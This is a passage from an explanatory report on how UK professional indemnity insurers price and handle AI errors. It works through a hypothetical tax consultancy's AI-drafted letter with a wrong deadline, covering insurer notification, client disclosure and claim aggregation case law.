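Lockton found that the cost of solicitors' primary cover, the first layer of insurance, fell by an average of 11% as a share of fee income in 2025/26. The fall was more than 15% for firms earning £5 million to £10 million, and about 12% for those earning £25 million or more. PI insurers would want to charge more if they expected AI mistakes to cause heavy losses soon.

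A firm's total bill can still rise when its rate falls. Suppose a law firm earned £1 million last year and paid 3% of it, or £30,000, for primary cover. An 11% cut reduces the rate to 2.67%. If the firm's fees have grown to £1.2 million, it now pays £32,040.

Competition is one reason for the fall. Shahid reports that insurers have been entering the solicitors' market and none have left. Lockton's *Solicitors PII Market Report 2026* (2026) notes that more insurers are sharing primary layers. An insurer that added £1,000 to a firm's premium for AI would risk losing the firm to a competitor that didn't.

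Claims haven't forced insurers to charge more for AI either. Zurich's *Specialty Lines in 2026* (2026) says the number of claims against solicitors is steady, though their value has generally risen. Zurich says solicitors who relied on flawed AI arguments have already faced negligence claims, but gives no number. It also reports that people without lawyers use AI to write much longer letters of claim, which take more time to analyse. AI can therefore add to an insurer's costs even when the solicitor never used it.

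Insurers also have little data to set prices with, since most past claims came from work done before AI was common. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, lists "information asymmetries" among the main obstacles to insuring generative AI. That is, a firm knows more about its risks than the insurer does, and short forms do little to correct this.

Claims-made cover also makes low prices more reasonable than they might seem. The 2026 premium doesn't have to cover every AI mistake made that year, because a claim made in a later year normally falls under that year's policy. If AI claims begin to rise in 2028, the insurer can raise its price for 2029.

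Falling prices therefore suggest that AI isn't yet costing PI insurers enough to outweigh competition, but they are weak evidence of how large AI losses will become. Insurers can cut prices even while they worry about AI. The Lloyd's Market Association noted in its survey report that many boards of Lloyd's underwriting businesses had recently ranked AI second only to geopolitical risk. Those rankings presumably include the insurers' own use of AI as well as their clients' mistakes.

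#### The unpriced exposure

Ed Ambrose, who runs UK professional indemnity (PI) at the insurer RSA, has said that PI insurers carry an unpriced exposure to generative AI, which means premiums include no specific amount for AI mistakes. Insurance Post's *Professional indemnity insurers unable to price for genAI exposure*, which reported his view, adds that claims seem inevitable.

If the consultancy's AI tool makes an error that a tired consultant would have made anyway, the ordinary premium already allows for it. Only an overall increase in claims would be unpriced. Mills & Reeve warns against assuming that adopting AI automatically makes a firm a greater risk. A tool that prevented more errors than it caused would make the firm cheaper to insure.

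The exposure could still be serious if thousands of firms relied on the same faulty tool. An insurer might then receive many claims in one year, before it could raise its prices.

#### Other professions

The evidence for other professions is less precise. Clyde & Co predicted that PI rates in general would fall quickly in 2025. Insurance Post's *Professional indemnity (PI)* page describes a market "swimming in capacity", meaning insurers want to sell more cover than firms need.

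Wren Insurance Association, a mutual insurer owned by architectural firms, charged its members extra because of claims connected with the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire. Like the price rises for American architects and engineers, this charge followed losses that insurers could already measure, but they can't yet measure losses from AI.

### Whether AI use changes what a firm pays

Slaughter and May's lawyers expect firms with strong AI controls to get better prices and terms, but they don't say how much better. The Lloyd's Market Association E&O report they were discussing doesn't mention premiums. In *AI is now a question on your PII proposal form*, Molyneux warns against promising an automatic cut in premiums for good governance. The warning deserves some weight because Molyneux co-founded Moverly, a property software company that would benefit from such a promise.

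Molyneux also gives an example of AI work that is insured separately. Orbital Witness, which makes property software for lawyers, backs its residential product with a policy from the insurer First Title. The policy provides £2 million of cover for less than £10 a transaction, and the law firm doesn't have to claim on its own PI insurance. An insurer can price a narrow, repeated task like this more easily than all the tasks a consultancy might give a chatbot.

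AI use may affect the terms of general PI cover before it affects the price. The Geneva Association reports that insurers often extend existing policies to generative AI with conditions or a "sublimit", a lower maximum payout for one kind of loss. If the consultancy had a £1 million policy with a £100,000 sublimit for AI, it would pay £300,000 of the redundancy claim itself, even if it had disclosed everything and its premium hadn't risen.

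The consultancy can find out how much its chatbot adds to its premium by asking its broker for two quotes, one that covers the chatbot's advice and one that excludes it. It should compare the limits and exclusions as well as the premiums.

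## What to do when an AI mistake is found

Suppose a tax consultancy uses an AI tool to draft a standard letter about a tax relief. The letter gives clients two years to claim the relief, but the law allows only one. The consultancy sends it to 55 unrelated businesses. On 1 December a manager notices the error. Forty clients have already missed the deadline, 15 still have time to claim, and nobody has complained. The consultancy's PI policy ends on 31 December.

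The consultancy should stop using the letter, keep the evidence, find any other affected work and notify its insurer. It should admit nothing without the insurer's consent, but it must still meet its professional duties to tell clients and, in some cases, its regulator about the mistake. It can take several of these steps on the same day.

### Stop using the letter and keep the evidence

Every new client who receives the letter could bring another claim, and sending it knowing about the error would be much harder to defend than having missed it. The consultancy should also remove copies from staff folders and from any software that sends the letter automatically.

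The consultancy should save the faulty template before anyone corrects it. It should also save the prompts, outputs, tool version, review notes and any documents that staff gave the tool, if these aren't already in the client files. Running the prompt again in March may produce a different answer. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* warns that it can be difficult to show why an AI system reached a decision, and that this uncertainty can raise legal costs.

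Good records may show whether the two-year deadline came from the tool or from an employee's prompt, and whether a reviewer checked it against the legislation. Staff should write down what happened without guessing who was to blame, because a client's lawyers may later see their emails. If the tool's supplier offers a refund in return for dropping any complaint, the consultancy should ask its insurer before accepting, since the deal could stop the insurer from recovering money from the supplier.

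### Find the other affected work

The consultancy can search its files for a distinctive sentence from the letter, then use its register of AI tools to see what else the same tool drafted. It should deal first with the clients whose deadlines are closest. If each client stands to lose £20,000, warning the 15 who can still claim would prevent £300,000 of losses.

The consultancy also learns from the search what to report to its insurer. But it shouldn't wait for the search to finish before reporting if the policy would end first.

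### Notify the insurer before the policy ends

If the consultancy notifies its insurer in December, later claims over the letter would fall under the current policy. If it says nothing and the clients complain in February, it may have no cover, even if it has renewed. The new policy will exclude claims arising from circumstances that the firm notified, or should have notified, the year before, according to Gatehouse Chambers' *It all depends on the circumstances*.

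Policies differ in how likely a claim has to be before a firm can or must notify its insurer. Some ask for notice of circumstances that "may" lead to a claim, while others ask for circumstances "reasonably expected" to lead to one. Simmons & Simmons' *Insurance claim notification* (2026) describes the "may" test as deliberately undemanding. If reasonable people could disagree about whether a claim is a real possibility, a firm can normally notify but doesn't have to. But the firm must notify when the policy requires it if any reasonable person would see a real risk, as they clearly would with forty missed deadlines. In less obvious cases, Frank Maher of Keystone Law told Shahid that firms should notify before renewal as a precaution.

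#### How a narrow or vague notice fails

A firm can know about a wide problem and still notify its insurer of only a small part of it. In *Ahmed v White & Co* (High Court, 2025), an accountancy firm had advised clients on investments that were supposed to bring tax relief. In March 2017 a barrister wrote to the firm on behalf of eight clients, and the firm's broker forwarded the letter to its insurer, Allianz. Many more clients later made claims, and they pursued Allianz directly because the firm became insolvent. Their claims were worth around £50 million, according to Edwin Coe's article *Ahmed v White & Co*.

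The judge decided that the barrister's letters gave notice of only the eight clients' claims, because they didn't suggest that other clients or investments had the same problem. A second notice described a group of cases, but these concerned advice from an associated firm. Some later emails did describe a wider problem, but they reached Allianz through White & Co's defence solicitors, and the policy required notice from the policyholder. CMS's *Ahmed v White & Co and Allianz* points out that a broker can give notice as the firm's agent, but defence solicitors working for both the firm and the insurer normally can't.

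Allianz's barrister compared the case to an imaginary lawyer who habitually tells injured clients that they have four years to sue, when the usual limit is three. If the lawyer reports one client's claim, the insurer doesn't automatically have notice of the others, even though the lawyer knows those clients received the same advice. The tax consultancy would have the same problem if it forwarded the first client's complaint without mentioning the other 39 clients.

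Vague notification caused trouble for the accountancy firm Kidsons in an older High Court case, *HLB Kidsons (A Firm) v Lloyds Underwriters*. Kidsons owned a company that sold flawed tax avoidance schemes. No client claimed before the policy ended in April 2002, so cover depended entirely on what the firm had notified. According to Pinsent Masons' *HLB Kidsons v Lloyd's Underwriters*, a reasonable reader of one letter "would have had no idea what circumstance, if any, was being notified".

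The Court of Appeal later accepted that Kidsons' notice covered more than the High Court had thought, but not the firm's entire tax-planning business. Mondaq's *Making sense of Kidsons* reports that the High Court also found the notice hadn't reached every insurer on the policy. A firm with several insurers, or with extra layers of cover, should make sure each insurer receives the notice.

#### Notifying a whole class of work

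A firm can notify its insurer of a problem before it has a complaint, a list of losses or even an explanation. Euro Pools, which installed movable floors and walls in swimming pools, told its insurer in February 2007 that several walls had failed and it wasn't sure why. In 2019 the Court of Appeal decided that the notification covered the general problem, not only the part the company then planned to replace, according to Fenchurch Law's *Court of Appeal plunges into notification issues*. Lawyers call it a "hornet's nest" or "can of worms" notification when a firm reports a problem before knowing its full scale or consequences.

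But the firm has to report a real problem, not a guess. The judge in another case, Kajima, said it wouldn't be enough to tell an insurer that a building might have some unknown design faults. The consultancy therefore couldn't notify its insurer about every letter it has written with AI just because AI makes mistakes. If it checked 20 of the tool's other letters before the policy ended and found wrong deadlines in three, it would have a much better basis for notifying the insurer about the whole group.

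A useful notice might read: "On 1 December we found that a standard letter drafted with an AI tool gives the wrong deadline for a tax relief. We sent it to the 55 clients on the attached list. At least 40 have missed the deadline, and we expect claims from them. We are checking other letters drafted with the same tool and have found similar errors in three of the first 20. Please treat this as notice of circumstances that may lead to one or more claims from any client who received these letters." White & Co's policy also required the firm to state when and how it learned of the problem, so the consultancy should check whether its own policy does too.

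A broad notice places future claims in one policy year, which is a disadvantage if other claims have already used up most of that year's limit. In the swimming pool case, the insurer argued for the broader reading.

### Tell clients without admitting liability

PI policies usually forbid a firm to admit liability or offer compensation without the insurer's consent, because the insurer will have to pay most of the bill and may have a defence the firm hasn't considered. For example, one of the forty clients might never have qualified for the relief. If the consultancy has already promised that client £20,000, the insurer may refuse to reimburse the consultancy.

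The Solicitors Regulation Authority's codes also require solicitors to be "honest and open with clients if things go wrong". If the client suffers a loss, the solicitor must put matters right if possible and promptly explain what happened and its likely impact. Beale & Co's *Guidance Note for Solicitors on Own Interest Conflicts* (2026) sets out these duties. Other professions have their own rules.

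Firms usually give the client the facts and leave the question of liability for later. They contact the insurer immediately, send it a draft of the client letter, and say when the letter needs to go out. For example, a consultancy could tell a client that its March letter to them gave a two-year deadline, that the correct period is one year, that the client's deadline passed in September, and that the client may want independent advice. It wouldn't say that it was negligent or that it will pay.

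The distinction isn't perfect, since a client who reads that letter will see that the advice was wrong. But anyone can look up the deadline, so the insurer loses little by letting the firm correct it. The letter leaves open whether the firm was careless and how much the client lost.

The firm shouldn't make the 15 clients who still have time to claim wait for the insurer to approve a carefully worded letter. Telling them the correct deadline prevents a loss and doesn't require any discussion of fault. The firm's professional duties still apply whatever the policy conditions, so if the insurer is slow to reply, the firm should send a short factual letter and keep a record of its attempts to get consent.

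After telling the client, a solicitor may have to stop acting. The codes forbid solicitors to act when their own interests conflict with the client's or there is a significant risk that they will, so a solicitor shouldn't advise a client on whether to sue the solicitor's own firm. Fixing the mistake can be more acceptable, for instance by asking the tax authority to accept a late claim. RPC's *What's gone wrong with putting things right?*, written under earlier rules, recommends weighing the risks and benefits of trying to fix a mistake. The firm should also ask its insurer whether it will pay for the attempt.

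Not every mistake needs to be reported to the regulator. Lockton's *Negligence and regulatory misconduct* advises firms to consider whether wrong advice resulted from a failure of supervision. The same error in 55 letters suggests a problem with the firm's system, so it is more likely to need reporting than a single slip. If possible, the insurer should see the report before it goes to the regulator, because an explanation of what went wrong can easily include an admission.

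### What forty claims would cost the firm

Aggregation means treating several related claims as one when applying the excess and the limit. Suppose the consultancy's policy has an excess of £10,000 and a limit of £2 million above that, both per claim. The 15 clients it warned in time lose nothing, and the other 40 each lose the same amount. The table ignores legal costs.

| Loss per client | Total loss | One claim: firm pays | One claim: insurer pays | Forty claims: firm pays | Forty claims: insurer pays |
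|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £8,000 | £320,000 | £10,000 | £310,000 | £320,000 | £0 |
| £20,000 | £800,000 | £10,000 | £790,000 | £400,000 | £400,000 |
| £60,000 | £2.4 million | £400,000 | £2 million | £400,000 | £2 million |
| £100,000 | £4 million | £2 million | £2 million | £400,000 | £3.6 million |

If the mistake costs each client £20,000, the firm is better off with one claim, because it pays the £10,000 excess once instead of forty times. At £100,000 per client, it is better off with forty claims, which would cost it £400,000 because each has its own limit, while a single claim would leave it paying the excess and the £1.99 million above the limit. The two readings cost the firm the same at £60,000 per client. The insurer's interests are the opposite of the firm's, and when they agree the policy, neither knows which reading will suit it.

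Other terms can change these results. If an accountancy firm with £2 million of fees had this policy, ICAEW's yearly cap of 3% of fees would reduce its total excess for forty claims from £400,000 to £60,000. If the £2 million limit applied to the whole year instead of to each claim, forty losses of £100,000 would cost the consultancy £2 million on either reading.

### Whether one faulty template makes one claim or many

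The leading case on solicitors' policies is the UK Supreme Court's *AIG Europe Limited v Woodman and others* (2017). A property company planned holiday resorts in Turkey and Morocco and raised money from private investors. Its solicitors held the money and were supposed to release it only when there was enough property to secure the investments. The investors said the solicitors released it without adequate security. The developments failed, and 214 investors claimed a total of more than £10 million.

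The solicitors' insurance policy had a limit of £3 million per claim and let the insurer, AIG, combine claims that arose from "similar acts or omissions in a series of related matters or transactions". AIG argued that all the claims counted as one, so it would pay no more than £3 million. Trustees representing the investors argued that each investor had a separate claim.

The UK Supreme Court rejected both arguments. On the facts before it, the investors in each resort had related transactions, because they were funding the same development and shared the protection of the same trust. The two resorts were strikingly similar, but this wasn't enough to connect them because they were on different sites and had separate trusts. There were therefore two groups of claims and up to £6 million of cover, although the court allowed the parties to argue about the facts again in a lower court.

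The judges required a "real connection" between the transactions, not just the same kind of mistake. They also said courts should interpret these clauses neutrally, since combining claims sometimes helps the insurer and sometimes the insured. *The Good, the Bad & the Ugly*, by Fenchurch Law, a firm that acts for policyholders, lists the case as "ugly", meaning the decision is bad for policyholders but seems correct.

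#### The case for forty claims

The consultancy's forty clients run unrelated businesses and share no project, contract or trust. If its policy used the solicitors' wording, the faulty letter would probably count as a similar mistake in forty unrelated matters. The matters could count as related if all forty clients had bought flats in the same building and the firm had used one faulty template for their leases.

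Narrow wording also favours separate claims. Insurance Post's *Mis-selling claim hit by aggregation failure* describes a case about around 22,000 claims for pension mis-selling.

Lloyds TSB, the bank facing those claims, had a £1 million excess on each one, and the individual losses were far smaller. The bank argued that all the losses came from its failure to train its advisers. Devereux Chambers' *Watch your Words* explains that in 2003 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, refused to combine the claims. To combine them, the policy required a "single act or omission" or a related series, and the relevant acts were the individual sales, not the poor training behind them. A client of the consultancy could similarly argue that its loss came from the letter it received, and that the writing of the template is only background.

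Human review can separate the claims further. If forty advisers each adapted the letter and decided it was correct, there were arguably forty failures. In Cox v Bankside, the court found no single cause when several Lloyd's underwriters made similar mistakes but each used their own judgement.

#### The case for one claim

Some policies combine all claims from "one source or original cause", which is much wider. Spire, a hospital company, faced claims from patients of the surgeon Ian Paterson. Some had needed surgery but received a negligent operation, while others hadn't needed surgery. Spire wanted two limits of £10 million each. HSF Kramer's *Spire and RSA contest aggregation again* (2022) reports that the Court of Appeal allowed only one, because the surgeon's conduct connected both groups. A template that gives every client the same wrong deadline seems at least as clear a common cause.

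In Ahmed v White & Co, the policy combined claims based on the "same" facts or on a "related" wrongful act. The High Court judge thought that advice to different investors was very similar but not identical, so it didn't meet the "same" facts test. It did meet the "related" act test for three kinds of tax-relief investment, because the firm had wrongly told all those clients that their investments complied with the law. The judge refused to combine the claims about four other kinds.

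This could matter for AI tools that write a new letter for each client. Forty letters from a chatbot may differ in wording and detail, unlike forty copies of one template. An insurer that has to show the "same" act would therefore have a stronger argument for connecting the template letters. Under "original cause" wording, a fault in the chatbot could connect its letters even if they all differed.

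| The policy combines claims from | Likely result for the consultancy's template |
|---|---|
| "One source or original cause" | One claim |
| The same facts, or a "related" wrongful act | Probably one claim, because every client got the same wrong advice |
| "Similar acts or omissions in a series of related matters or transactions" | Probably forty claims |
| A "single act or omission" or a related series | Probably forty claims, though the insurer could argue that approving the template was the single act |

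No English court appears to have decided the question for an AI template yet. However, the High Court held in Ahmed that notification and aggregation are separate questions, rejecting Allianz's argument that claims covered by one notice must count as one claim. The consultancy can therefore report all 55 clients in a single notice and still argue that it faces 40 claims.

A firm with many small clients generally benefits from wide aggregation wording, and a firm with a few large clients from narrow wording. Solicitors have less choice, because their regulator limits how far insurers can combine claims under the compulsory cover. Legal Futures' *Aggregation fears “set to drive up cost” of indemnity insurance* reported that some insurers considered leaving the solicitors' market after a 2024 Court of Appeal decision on those limits. Insurers have since been entering that market, so the fear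 of a shortage seems exaggerated.

### When many firms use the same model

An aggregation clause combines only claims under the same firm's policy. If the consultancy's AI tool gave the same wrong deadline to 50 consultancies with the same insurer, each would still have its own policy and limit. If forty clients of each firm lost £100,000 each, the insurer would pay £100 million in total if each firm's losses counted as one claim, or £180 million if they counted as forty. If each client lost £20,000, it would pay £39.5 million with one claim per firm, or £20 million with forty. Which wording saves the insurer money again depends on the size of the losses.

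Chubb warns that dependence on the same suppliers could make AI losses more "correlated", meaning more likely to happen together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance a year of an AI error that costs the insurer £2 million. If the errors are independent, about ten firms will have one in a typical year, costing £20 million in total, and more than 20 rarely will. If all 1,000 firms rely on one model and its errors affect them all at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £2 billion in the other. The average annual cost is the same, but an insurer that has collected £25 million in premiums needs far more additional capital to survive the second pattern.

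Real losses would fall between these extremes, because firms ask different questions and some would catch the error before it reached a client. Careful checking therefore protects insurers from a shared failure as well as each firm from its own mistakes.

Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, partly to survive years like that. Its aggregation wording, which determines how losses are combined, matters too. According to Devereux Chambers, English courts treat an "event" as something that happens at a particular time, while a "cause" can be a continuing state of affairs. A supplier's faulty update on 3 June might count as an event, but a weakness that had always been in the model probably wouldn't. An insurer whose reinsurance combines losses only by event might therefore have to bear many of the losses itself.

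To estimate this exposure, an insurer needs to know which models its clients use and for what work. It can't learn that from a proposal form whose only question about AI is whether the firm has an AI policy. Even product names may not be enough, since two tools with different names can run on the same model.
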